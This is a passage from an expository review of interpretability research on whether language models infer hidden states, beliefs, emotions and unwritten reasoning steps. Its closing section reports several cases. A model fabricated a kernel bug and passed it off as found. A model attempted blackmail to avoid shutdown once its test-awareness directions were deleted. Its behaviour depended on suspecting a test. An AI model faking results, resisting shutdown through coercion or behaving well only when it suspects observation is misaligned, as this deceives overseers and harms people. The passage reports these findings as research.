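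Jerpelea therefore recalculated the averages using only tokens from before the first switch, and the ring disappeared from the plot. But a ring could still exist in another plane, so Jerpelea looked for the plane in which the eight points best fitted a circle in the correct order. This fit explained 38% of the variation among the points at layer 11. Of the 2,520 ways to arrange eight states on a ring, the correct one fitted best. In both control students, it ranked near the middle.

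The correct order had about a 1 in 2,520 chance of ranking first by luck, so the student had very probably learned something about the order. But the effect is modest, because the correct order explained only nine percentage points more than the average over all the orderings. That average has to be 2/7, or about 29%, since eight points vary around their average in seven dimensions and a circle uses two of them.

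Jerpelea tested one ring, one set of directions and one writer, and did not intervene on the student's activations, so the results belong on the first level of the ladder of evidence. Of these experiments, it is still the closest to the writer claim, although the writer was another language model. The hidden variable was a change inside the writer that nobody recorded in the text, and the student inferred it from its faint effects on word choice.

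### Hidden states in general-purpose models

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, tested whether models trained on ordinary text could infer the states of an unfamiliar process from the prompt alone. They gave 12 models long sequences from 75 hidden Markov models. As the sequences got longer, the 12 models' predictions usually approached those of an ideal observer who knew the process.

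In Qwen3-1.7B, probes could read the ideal observer's beliefs, and changing the corresponding activations usually changed the predictions to match. But other quantities correlate with those beliefs, so Dai and colleagues compared several. Predictions changed most reliably when they replaced an estimate based on a short window of recent tokens. They conclude that the models approximate the ideal answer from recent tokens rather than updating a belief through the whole sequence.

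A probe could read the beliefs well from the activations of another model, OLMo-2-1B, but even replacing a whole activation didn't produce the predictions those beliefs implied. Replacing the activation in the last layer should transfer the model's own prediction, so the model apparently never turned the information into good predictions.

In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched for belief triangles in Gemma 2 9B as it processed ordinary web text, where nobody knows the right answer. Levinson found 13 groups of features that seemed to form triangles or similar shapes with more corners. In five of these groups, a text's position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did. This was not true of any of three randomly assembled groups.

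Steering supported only one of the five, the one whose corners seemed to stand for writing in the first, second and third person. Its steering score was 0.42, but one of the random groups scored 0.36. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary. Grammatical person is also usually visible in the text rather than hidden.

### Facts scattered across the training data

In all these experiments, the model infers a hidden variable from the text it is given. A model might also infer one from its training data as a whole and store it in its weights. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested this by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which means training them further on a small, specialized set of examples, none of which revealed the hidden quantity on its own.

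In one task, the examples gave distances and directions between "City 50337" and known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. The researchers then asked what City 50337 was, without including any of the examples in the prompt or letting the model reason in writing. The answer was Paris. They used four other cities in the same way, and four other kinds of task:

| Task | What an example showed | Hidden quantity | Result for GPT-3.5 |
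|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | A distance or direction to a known city | Which city it is | Named the right city 56% of the time |
| Coins | The outcome of coin flips | How biased the coin is | Gave answers that separated 70% coins from 80% coins in 22 of 24 fine-tuned models |
| Functions | An input and an output | The formula | Defined most of the simple functions, but struggled with more complex ones |
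| Mixture of functions | Three inputs and outputs from one of two unnamed functions | Which two functions were in use | Poor, but better than the baseline |
| Parity | Whether the sum of several hidden 0s and 1s was odd or even | The value of each | Gave the right value a probability of 80% on average |

The coin task shows how much evidence a model can combine. Telling a 70% coin from an 80% coin with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models weren't very accurate when asked for the bias directly, but those trained on the 80% coin consistently gave 80% a higher probability.

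The models could also use what they had inferred. When asked which food was common in the unnamed city, with foods from neighbouring countries as the wrong options, they gave the right answer an average probability of 57%. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted.

The fine-tuned models are unlikely to have memorized the examples and worked out the answer, such as the city, only when asked. Treutlein and colleagues tested this by putting up to 200 of the examples directly into GPT-3.5's prompt. On all five tasks, it did worse than after fine-tuning, and it essentially failed at locations, coins and parity. The researchers also warn that results varied a lot between runs and with the wording of the question.

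### What does fine-tuning store?

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, examined Gemma 3 12B after similar training. When they trained a small set of additional weights in a single layer, those weights added almost the same vector to the activations regardless of the text. Training a single such vector from scratch also worked. For the location task, they added the vector only at the tokens of the city's code name.

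Their explanation is that the model already has a concept of Tokyo, for example, along with everything it knows about the city, so fine-tuning only has to find a vector that leads from the code name to that concept. This makes the result less mysterious but also narrower, since connecting evidence to an existing concept is easier than forming a new one. The result is also fragile, because the model almost completely failed to identify the locations and functions when Wang and colleagues trained additional weights in every layer.

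In some later experiments, the hidden variables are more like properties of a writer. Wang and colleagues describe earlier work in which models trained to pick the risky option in a series of choices could later report that they were risky, although no example labelled the options. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) mentions a model that was trained on insecure code and then described its own code as insecure. According to *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), models can also learn which sources in their training data are reliable and absorb more from them. A source's reliability is a hidden fact about a writer that a model can infer only by comparing many texts.

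The same kind of learning can also produce errors. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *Generalization or Hallucination?* that training led five language models to associate facts that occur together, whether or not one causes the other. The models therefore drew correct conclusions in some cases and false ones in others. A model could likewise associate a style of writing with a motive that people who write that way don't have.

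### How planted variables differ from thoughts

The planted variables are much simpler than a writer's thoughts. Mess3 has three states and Jerpelea's ring has eight, and both influence every token in the text, unlike a passing idea. As Shai and colleagues noted in 2024, a full set of beliefs about the causes of natural language would also need more dimensions than a model's activations have. A real model would therefore have to compress those beliefs, and nobody knows what it would discard.

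The text also had no effect on Jerpelea's variable, because a random process had set the variable's whole path before Gemma wrote anything. People, however, often change their minds because of what they have just written. To learn the ring, a student had to learn how one state follows another, but not how writing a sentence can give the writer a new idea.

Most importantly, few of these variables are reasoning procedures. The process with two random bits comes close, but the calculation that determines its third bit has only one step. The functions that Treutlein and colleagues used map inputs to outputs, and as with Maya and Tom, you can't tell from the answers which procedure produced them.

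A closer test would use a writer that works through a problem in several known steps but omits from the text some steps that affect what comes later. Researchers could then check whether a model trained on the text represents the omitted steps, and whether changing its representation of one changes its predictions in the right way.

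## Do models represent the beliefs, goals and feelings of people in a text?

To test the writer claim on models trained on ordinary text, researchers write stories in which they decide what each character believes. Most use a design from child psychology called a false-belief task. In one example, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. The child must say where Sally will look for the marble. The right answer is the basket, because Sally doesn't know that Anne moved it. A child who tracks only the marble will say the box.

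Leading models now do as well as people on many tests of this kind, according to the overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). But stories like Sally's are common in training text, so researchers also examine the models' activations.

### Probing for what a character believes

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, stories that were each followed by a statement. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk, which Noor either sees or doesn't. The statement might be "The milk pitcher contains oat milk". The researchers recorded the activations of every attention head (one of the parallel units that bring in information from earlier positions) and trained linear probes on them to tell whether the statement was true and whether Noor would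 think so.

Many heads revealed whether the statement was true. Most did no better than chance on Noor's view, but a group in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy. Simple differences in wording can't explain this, because whether Noor would agree depends on both which milk the statement mentions and whether she saw the swap, and neither fact alone predicts the answer.

Without any intervention, Mistral answered 95% of questions correctly when the character's belief was true and 33% when it was false. Zhu and colleagues then steered the model's activations in the direction for "true for the character but false in reality". Accuracy on false beliefs doubled to 66%, while accuracy on true beliefs fell to 85%. Steering in a random direction made almost no difference. In a second model, DeepSeek-7B, accuracy on false beliefs rose from 47% to 74%, but the share of stories for which the model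 got both versions right rose only from 37% to 38%. Steering seems to have made DeepSeek favour outdated answers whether or not the character had seen the change.

Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, trained similar probes on 12 models from the Pythia and Llama-2 families. Probes for what was true in the story reached 95% accuracy even in a model with 70 million parameters. Probes for the character's belief, where chance is 50%, reached about 80% in the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 but only about 60% in the 12-billion-parameter Pythia. Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed at chance, so memorization doesn't explain the better results.

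The researchers then changed the prompts in ways that shouldn't matter, by putting ten random tokens before the statement or adding a second statement from an unrelated story. Both changes generally made the character's belief harder to read. So did specifying that the statement referred to the end of the story, which the researchers had expected to help. Accuracy in reading what was true in the story stayed at about 95% or higher. These models' representations of a character's belief were therefore more fragile than their representations of what was true.

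Further training to turn the models into assistants raised probe accuracy by as much as 29 percentage points in the smaller ones. The results from the smaller models are therefore weaker evidence for the argument from prediction, since much of what the probes found came from this further training. It made little difference in the largest model, Llama-2-70B, so learning to predict text may be enough for a large model to form these representations.

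Steering worked better in the assistant version of Llama-2-13B than in DeepSeek. Adding a single vector raised the share of stories where the model answered both the true-belief and false-belief versions correctly from 47% to 91%. A vector that only pushed the model towards outdated answers couldn't have done this, because it would have made the true-belief answers worse.

Models' answers can be as fragile as the probes. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) describes a common finding that models respond to what a character has seen, but less than people do, and that small changes to a story break the effect. On one set of stories that researchers chose for their difficulty, GPT-4o got 9% right and Llama-3.1-70B got none. Both models date from 2024, and adults sometimes fail altered stories too. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer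 Language Models* (2026) found that larger models in the Olmo 2 family were more accurate on false beliefs.

### How a model connects a character to a belief

A probe can find a belief without revealing how the model worked it out. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the steps in Llama-3-70B. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The model finds the answer roughly like this:

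1. It marks Bob and the bottle as first, and Carla and the cup as second. Each mark occupies a small part of the activations at those words.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores the marks for Carla and the cup, along with a mark for coffee's own place in the order of drinks.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it copies their marks to the end of the prompt. Attention uses them to find the matching marks at "coffee", and retrieves only the mark for "second drink".
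4. Attention uses that mark to find the second drink, and retrieves the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call each of these searches a lookback. To test the account, they used a second story in which Carla goes first and fills the cup with tea. They copied activations from the end of that prompt to the end of the original one. The model's answer changed from coffee to tea when they copied from layers after the 56th, and from coffee to beer when they copied from layers 34 to 52.

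The account predicts the answer "beer", even though it is wrong for both questions. At that depth, the copied activations should contain only the mark for "first drink", and the first drink in the original story is beer. This is evidence at the third level of the ladder, because the intervention produced a specific answer that the hypothesis had predicted and that would otherwise be odd.

Without further information, the correct answer to "What does Carla believe the bottle contains?" is "unknown". If the story says that Carla can observe Bob, the correct answer becomes "beer". The researchers found that the model forms another mark at the sentence about who can see whom, and later uses it to look up what the observed character did. Copying activations from a story in which one character could see the other changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the correct drink.

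Prakash and colleagues used very simple stories and analysed only those where the model already answered correctly. So the lookbacks explain how the model succeeds, but not how often it does or what goes wrong when ten random tokens disrupt a probe.

In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) studied how models keep a belief apart from the truth, using texts like "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." In Qwen, Mistral and OLMo models, they found one part of the activations that holds a colour and another that selects whether the answer comes from Anna's belief or from reality. Changing the colour part affected answers about reality almost as much as answers about Anna's belief, with 89% to 95% of the effect carrying over. The colour was therefore not labelled as a belief. Changing the selecting part switched the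 answer between blue and red without bringing in a colour from another text.

The same part held the colour whether the text stated Anna's belief or the model had to infer it from what she had seen. This helps the writer claim, since people rarely state their beliefs. However, Steele and colleagues located these parts with distributed alignment search, which Liu and Chen showed can succeed through pathways a model doesn't normally use. But Steele and colleagues also removed the selecting part during ordinary processing, and concluded that the models rely on it.

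### Beliefs and outdated photographs

A belief, like a photograph, can become outdated when the world changes. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) tested whether models treat outdated beliefs and outdated photographs alike. In one story, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away before Bob moves it to Juniper Lane. In another, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before Bob moves it. A third version uses Python code in which one variable either keeps a copy of a list's old contents or changes along with the list.

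The researchers copied the output of one attention head at a time between matched prompts and measured the effect on the answer. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, one group of heads signalled whether the belief, photograph or copy was out of date, and a later group retrieved the answer. Mostly the same heads affected the answer in each version. The effects of heads for beliefs correlated at 0.90 with those for code and at 0.76 with those for photographs.

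Steering gave more direct evidence. On questions about characters such as Alice, a direction calculated from the photograph stories shifted the log-odds between the two answers by 23.2, compared with 20.9 for a direction calculated from beliefs and 15.6 for one calculated from code. The belief direction transferred less well to the other versions. It had 68% of the photograph direction's effect on questions about photographs and 36% of the code direction's effect on questions about code. So the versions share some, but not all, of their mechanism.

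The writer claim doesn't require a mechanism specific to minds, so this result doesn't refute it. A model that keeps an outdated location for Alice represents something she believes. But the result limits what success on false-belief tasks can prove. A mechanism that works equally well for photographs, which have no desires, can't be what represents Alice's wish for tacos. Sahin and colleagues did not test intentions, desires or beliefs about other people's beliefs, and they leave open whether the models have other mechanisms specific to beliefs.

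There is much less evidence about goals. The closest result comes from Tsvilodub and colleagues' flight experiment, where probes could detect what a user cared about, but the researchers had trained the models specially for that task.

### Users and other speakers

A chatbot's user is a real writer whose traits the conversation may never mention. Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, read a user's age, education and other traits from a chatbot's activations. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, cite that work as one of several examples of changing a model's behaviour by steering its activations along particular directions.

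Traits such as age are easier to infer than beliefs. Someone who mentions homework is probably young, so a probe for age could succeed just by detecting the topic. A stricter test would use conversations in which people of different ages discuss the same things in similar words. Natural language autoencoders could reveal inferences about users that nobody thought to probe for, though some of these may come from the verbalizer instead of the model being studied.

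Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues studied a different hidden variable, the kind of person who is speaking. Their prompts contained up to 128 exchanges in which a chatbot answered yes-or-no questions about itself as a psychopath would, for example by agreeing that it would do anything to get what it wants. They then measured how likely Llama-3.1-8B was to answer a new question in the same way. In some runs they also steered the model towards or away from this persona. They model the result as

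log-odds of the persona = a × m + b + γ × N^(1 − α)

Here m is the strength of steering, N is the number of examples and b is the log-odds with no examples or steering. The constant a determines how much steering matters, γ how much the examples matter, and α how quickly additional examples lose their influence.

Suppose a = 2, b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. Without steering, the probability of the persona is 12% after 16 examples, 50% after 36 and 88% after 64. A model could therefore seem unaffected by the first dozen examples and then change quite suddenly, even though the evidence had been building all along. With steering at m = 1, the probability reaches 50% after 16 examples instead of 36.

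The researchers fitted the four constants for each of five personas, then predicted the model's behaviour at steering strengths they had left out of the fit. The predicted and actual probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98. The formula also predicted how many examples would make the persona more likely than not.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues interpret the examples as evidence about who is speaking, and steering as a change to the prior, the probability before any evidence. This fits Andreas's argument that models infer an author and continue the text accordingly. But the formula describes average behaviour, and a good fit doesn't show that the model calculates a prior and updates it. Adding a constant to the log-odds could equally represent a different prior or extra evidence. If the examples were independent pieces of evidence, an ideal Bayesian would also give each one the same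 weight, making α zero. Steering had no clear effect on some models, such as Phi-4-mini.

### Emotions in conversations and stories

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for representations of emotions by having Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. To get a vector for each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over that emotion's stories, subtracted the average for all emotions, and removed the main patterns of variation found in emotionally neutral text.

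The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one prompt, a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. When the researchers changed one digit of the dose, from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, activity along the "terrified" vector increased in later layers. This suggests that the model combined the dose with its context. The researchers interpret the activity as reflecting the model's assessment of the situation. It was not measuring the user's feelings, since the user said they felt great.

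The vectors can also separate a user's feelings from the tone of the reply. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages that called for a reply in a different emotional tone from the user's, such as a complaint that the last answer was useless. The vectors' activity at the end of the user's message correlated at only 0.11 with their activity just before the reply. Activity just before the reply predicted the reply's emotions much better than activity at the end of the user's message.

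If a text says that one person is calm and another is angry, the model has to track whose emotion is whose. Sofroniew and colleagues found that when the text mentioned one of them again, the vector for that person's emotion became active in later layers, while the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low. The model seems to retrieve each emotion when it is needed, much as Llama-3-70B looks up a drink.

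The model may also keep a constant record of each character's feelings, including feelings the character hides. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for one by training a probe on dialogues to identify which of 15 emotions a character felt, where chance is about 7%. The probe was right 76% of the time when the character concealed the emotion, and 39% of the time when the character talked about something neutral. However, a preamble to each dialogue described the character's emotional state, so the model didn't have to infer it. On ordinary documents, the passages that activated the probe most strongly had little emotional content, so the researchers suspect that it had learned quirks of their dialogues. If a constant record exists, they think it is either nonlinear or implicit in the information that attention can retrieve.

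In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) tracked six emotions (happiness, sadness, anger, surprise, fear and disgust) through a story. After each sentence, they asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to rate the story so far on each emotion from 0 to 10. In one story, happiness drops when the hero falls into a hole, and sadness rises when he finds frightened creatures trapped there. When he rescues them, happiness rises and sadness falls.

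The researchers then ran the model on the stories without asking about emotions, and trained linear probes to predict its ratings from its activations. The probes' typical error on new stories was 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The activations therefore contained information that predicted the ratings even when the model wasn't asked for them.

They also made two maps of the emotions, one from the model's ratings and one from its activations. Each emotion's place on a map was the average position of sentences that scored especially high for it. The distances between emotions on the two maps had a correlation of 0.92, so pairs that were close in the ratings, such as sadness and anger, were usually close in the activations too.

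That figure measures how closely two maps of the same model agree, not how accurately the model recognizes emotions. It is also based on only the 15 distances between six emotions, and a set of arbitrary concepts with no obvious structure still gave a correlation of 0.71. Comparing the layout with people's ratings is more informative about whether it makes sense. Distances on the ratings map had a correlation of 0.93 with distances based on how people rate the pleasantness and intensity of emotion words. Sofroniew and colleagues found a similar layout in Claude but were not surprised, since a much simpler model of word meanings might well produce it.

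Steering is better evidence that the model uses these representations. When Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues steered towards happiness, the story's path moved towards the happy part of the map. Steering towards sadness also raised ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. Side effects like these were usually larger for emotions that were closer together. Steering a single layer with directions from the probes had little effect because later layers corrected the change, so the researchers steered seven layers at once.

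The ratings describe the whole story. A comedy about a miserable man might get a high score for happiness, so these probes don't establish that the model represents what the man feels. Sofroniew and colleagues' test with two people comes closer to showing this, although the text named both people's emotions.

### States and sequences of steps

The studies in this section look for representations of a person's state, such as a belief, a trait or an emotion. Reasoning is a sequence of steps that takes a person from one state to another, as when Tom works out 42 and then subtracts ten. Studies of whether models represent such steps seem to be much rarer. Altabaa and Lafferty's probes could detect which strategy a solution followed, but the steps were written in the text.

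Evidence that a model represents people's mental states doesn't show that it represents the steps in their thinking. A story's path through sadness and relief is a sequence of states, and it leaves out whatever thoughts led from one to the next. Lookbacks are a sequence of steps, but they are steps in the model's computation. Carla knows what is in her cup because she filled it, without looking up the second drink in a list.

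Asking a model what a character will do comes closest to testing whether it represents the character's reasoning. Noor wants oat milk and thinks the pitcher contains it, so she will probably use it. Zhu and colleagues list results for several older models on questions about characters' beliefs and actions. When the character's belief was false, the original Claude identified the belief correctly 82% of the time but predicted the resulting action only 28% of the time. The figures were 69% and 19% for GPT-3.5, and 98% and 81% for GPT-4.

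The weaker models could often identify what a character believed without using that belief to predict what the character would do next. GPT-4 did much better, and current models may do better still. But even a perfect score would not show whether a model represents how Noor makes her decision, because the model could predict her action directly from what she saw.

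## Do models carry out reasoning steps that they never write down?

Just as a model could predict what Noor will do without representing how she decides, it could answer a two-step question without taking both steps. If asked for the currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, it might link the tower directly to the euro without computing "France". The computation claim is that models do compute intermediate steps like this without writing them down. This claim is easier to test than the writer claim because researchers can choose questions whose steps they already know.

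### Evidence before 2026

In 2024, Li and colleagues tested models on two-step factual questions. They used the logit lens to read the intermediate answer from a model's middle layers. When they then changed the activations along the directions they had decoded, the model's final answer changed too.

A school arithmetic problem may mention quantities that the solution doesn't need, so anyone solving it has to work out which ones matter before calculating. Ye and colleagues (2024) trained a model on school arithmetic and used probes to find that it had worked out which quantities it needed before it started writing. This evidence belongs on the first level of the ladder, since a probe can't show that the model used this information to write the solution.

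Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used attribution graphs to trace reasoning steps that Claude 3.5 Haiku did not write down. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the answer became "Sacramento". The graph also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model used both a two-step route and a shortcut.

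Lindsey and colleagues also studied how the model writes rhymes. After a first line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" were active before the model began the second line, which it ended with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed those features, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. But they report that their graphs gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples show that a model can take steps it doesn't write down, but not how often it does.

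### Swapping a spider for an ant

The most extensive evidence comes from Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They used the Jacobian lens, which lists the words an activation makes a model more likely to produce, now or later. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answered "8", and the lens listed "spider" at intermediate layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer.

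To test whether the model used this intermediate, the researchers measured the strengths of the directions for "spider" and "ant" in each activation h and exchanged them:

new h = h − (s − a) × (v_spider − v_ant)

Here s and a are the two strengths, and each v is a word's direction. If s is 3 and a is 0.2, the swap removes 2.8 units of "spider" and adds 2.8 units of "ant". The rest of the activation stays the same. After the swap, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

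This result reaches the third level of the ladder, because when the researchers inserted the direction for "ant", the model answered 6, the right number of legs. If the direction had only made the model more likely to say "ant", the answer wouldn't have been 6.

They repeated the test on 50 two-step questions, each time swapping the intermediate for a random alternative of the same kind. The answer that matched the new intermediate became the model's first choice in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

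In some of the failures, the model may have used a shortcut, like the direct link from Dallas to Austin. Gurnee and colleagues expect that others occurred because the model represents some intermediates along directions that don't match any single word. A success rate of 70% is therefore not an estimate of how often the model reasons in two steps.

The successful swaps could also have inserted the answer along with the animal, if the direction for "ant" happened to contain some of the direction for "6". To check this, the researchers swapped either the intermediates or the answers themselves at different ranges of layers. If swapping the intermediate had worked by inserting the answer, both kinds of swap should have taken effect at the same depth. In successful trials on Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate took effect about 17% earlier, so the model seems to have used the animal before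 it had computed the number.

A swap also redirected a planned rhyme. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", Sonnet 4.5 continued with "Prepared to face the coming fight", and "fight" appeared in the lens at the start of that second line. When the researchers swapped it for "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead of "coming fight", so the plan had influenced the word before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

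In a third kind of test, researchers showed the model a history of choices between A and B that ended in A. They told it that the last outcome had made it happy or, in another version, sad, and asked it to consider whether to repeat its choice or switch. The model answered with a single letter. Both strategies were named in the prompt, but only the one that suited the outcome was strong in the lens. When the researchers swapped the strategies between the happy and sad versions, the model's choice flipped in both.

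### One step, many uses

If a model has really computed "France", it should be able to use that result to answer different kinds of questions about the country. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research for general readers, describes four questions about France's capital, language, continent and currency. The researchers made the same swap from France to China in each, and Claude answered "Beijing", "Chinese", "Asia" and "Yuan". Anthropic argues that a single edit couldn't have changed all the answers if Claude stored the country separately for each type of question.

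The swap worked less consistently on a wider range of concepts, giving the matching answer in only 76 of 192 trials. Doubling its strength raised this to 101. Countries worked best and number words worst, and swaps tended to fail when the original concept had been weak in the lens. To explain the poor results with numbers, Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may calculate with small numbers in some way the lens can't detect, or that its representations of them may not line up with the number words.

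### A small part of the activation does most of the work

The set of activations that the lens can describe with a few words is called the J-space. At a typical position in the middle layers, about 25 words are active, and together they account for less than 10% of the variation in the activations. Most of what the model represents about an intermediate such as China is therefore outside the J-space, and that larger part might produce the answer.

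To compare the two parts, Gurnee and colleagues first found a direction for each intermediate without using the lens. For China, they averaged the activations from prompts that implied China through different clues and asked different things about it, then subtracted the average across all intermediates. They split this direction into a J-space part, built from up to 25 word directions, and a remainder. The J-space part usually explained only 10% to 15% of the direction's variance.

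They then ran swaps on 90 two-step questions:

| What the researchers swapped | Trials in which the answer changed to match |
|---|---|
| The direction for the word itself | 60% |
| The J-space part of the averaged direction | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space part held at its normal values | 6% |

The last row helps explain the 28%. After the researchers inserted the remainder for another country, later layers could infer that country and add its word to the J-space. When the researchers prevented this, most of the effect disappeared. The intermediate therefore seems to reach the answer through the small, verbalizable part.

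A test of simple reports gave a similar result. Asked to think of a sport and then name it, Sonnet 4.5 said "Soccer", but it said "Rugby" after soccer was swapped for rugby in its internal activity. Across many categories, swapping the J-space parts of concepts put the new item among the model's five likeliest answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainders, with the changes scaled to the same size, did so in only 5%. This result is less surprising than the one for two-step questions, because the lens picks out directions by their effect on what the model says.

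These experiments don't completely rule out the problem that Liu and Chen identified, in which an intervention produces the expected answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Although a swap leaves most of the activation unchanged, it can create an unnatural combination, with "ant" in the J-space and the rest of the activation suited to a spider. But an abnormal pathway seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because it would have to produce the right capitals, leg counts and rhymes for many different swaps.

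### Two intermediates in a row

All the questions so far have one intermediate result. Gurnee and colleagues also asked Opus 4.5 to calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, which has two, and it answered correctly without writing out any steps. At the final position in the prompt, 21 became the lens's top result about 71% of the way through the network. 42 followed about eight percentage points later, and the answer, 49, came only in the last few layers. The researchers then patched activations at different depths and found that each number affected the calculation at about the depth where the lens had shown it.

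The model can also calculate while it writes about something else. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 had to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, and nothing in the copied sentence revealed the calculation. But partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine", then "seven" in later layers, and then the rest of "crookedly" in the last few layers.

This capacity is limited. The model could hold two concepts at the same position, but it had difficulty holding a concept while also solving a multi-step sum. When it read lists of unrelated words, only about six appeared in the lens at any comma, and only one or two at any layer. When the lists came from one category, such as animals, the lens showed many members of the category, including some the model hadn't read yet. The figure of 25 active words therefore overstates how many separate ideas the model can hold.

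The depth of the network also limits how many steps can follow one another. A transformer processes each token in a fixed number of layers, and the lens gives meaningful results only from about 38% to 92% of the way through. If each step took as many layers as the one from 21 to 42, fewer than seven would fit in that range. This estimate is rough, because some steps may take fewer layers and the model can begin work at earlier tokens. But a long enough chain of dependent steps won't fit, so the model has to write something down.

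### Which tasks depend on unspoken steps?

Much of what a model infers doesn't have to pass through the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and it could still detect a French sentence that the researchers had inserted.

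The contrast was even clearer with line lengths. When the model continued a passage with regular line breaks, it broke the lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared and the model answered "46". Swapping every number in the forties for the corresponding one in the sixties changed the answer to "65". When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from "F" to "S". The same swap did not change where the model broke its lines.

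The model must have had information about line length in all three cases, but it used the J-space only when it had to report the number or do something unusual with it. As with tense and dialect earlier, a model may have inferred something even when the lens doesn't show it.

The researchers also tried removing the J-space contents altogether. At each position, over a range of layers, they deleted the ten strongest word directions. They spared any word that was already among the model's ten likeliest next tokens, so that they wouldn't simply delete the answer. On most ordinary text, this changed the model's predictions much less than it did on two-step questions. They then tested the damaged Sonnet 4.5 on 14 tasks:

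| What the model had to do | Tasks | Effect of the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Choose an option or judge a text | Multiple-choice exam questions, odd one out, sentiment, whether a sentence is grammatical | Little or none, even with the heaviest deletion |
| Copy an answer from a passage | Reading comprehension | Little or none, even with the heaviest deletion |
| Produce an answer or text of its own | Two-step questions, quiz questions, analogies, simple ciphers, translation, summaries, sonnets | Scores fell well below those of an intact Haiku 4.5 |
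| Solve school maths problems | With written steps, and without | Much less damage with written steps |

Accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero with the heaviest deletion. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the J-space supports flexible reasoning, but that automatic processing can work without it.

However, the table suggests a different division. Every task on which performance held up let the model select or judge something it had been given, and almost every task on which performance fell required it to produce content. Performance fell on quiz questions too, though many of them need no intermediate step. Some of the damage may therefore have come from trouble recalling any concept that wasn't in the prompt. That can't explain everything, because the model could still write fluent prose, and the specific swaps show that it uses intermediates. But the deletion results alone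 are weaker evidence about reasoning than they first appear.

The maths problems are the most informative comparison because the problems were the same with and without written steps. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model relied less on the J-space when it could write down its intermediate results, so written and unwritten steps seem to be partly interchangeable.

### Suspicions and plans

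The same method can show assessments and intentions that a model's output leaves out. When an auditing program gave Opus 4.5 invented search results, the model ignored them in its reply without explaining why. As the model processed the search results, the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that the model had recognized an attempt to manipulate it.

In another case, from an internal coding session, Opus 4.6 had to find a bug in an operating system's kernel. After failing, it decided to insert a bug and present it as one it had found. The lens showed "panic" at the comma where the model changed course, then "fake" at the word "add", before the model had written anything that suggested deception. Gurnee and colleagues treat "panic" elsewhere in their paper as an emotional reaction, but a "kernel panic" is also a type of system crash, and readers can't tell from a list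 of single words which meaning applies.

These readings show what was in the J-space but not what effect it had. The researchers tested this in a scenario where Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model attempted blackmail in 0 of 180 runs, but in 13 of 180 after the researchers deleted the directions for 28 words and word fragments, such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation".

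The suspicion that the scenario was a test had therefore helped prevent blackmail, though in most runs the model still refused on ethical grounds. But the model wrote this suspicion in its reasoning in 71% of runs before the deletion and 3% afterwards, so it was often not a hidden step. The experiment shows that the directions matter for both written and unwritten reasoning, but it doesn't separate the two.

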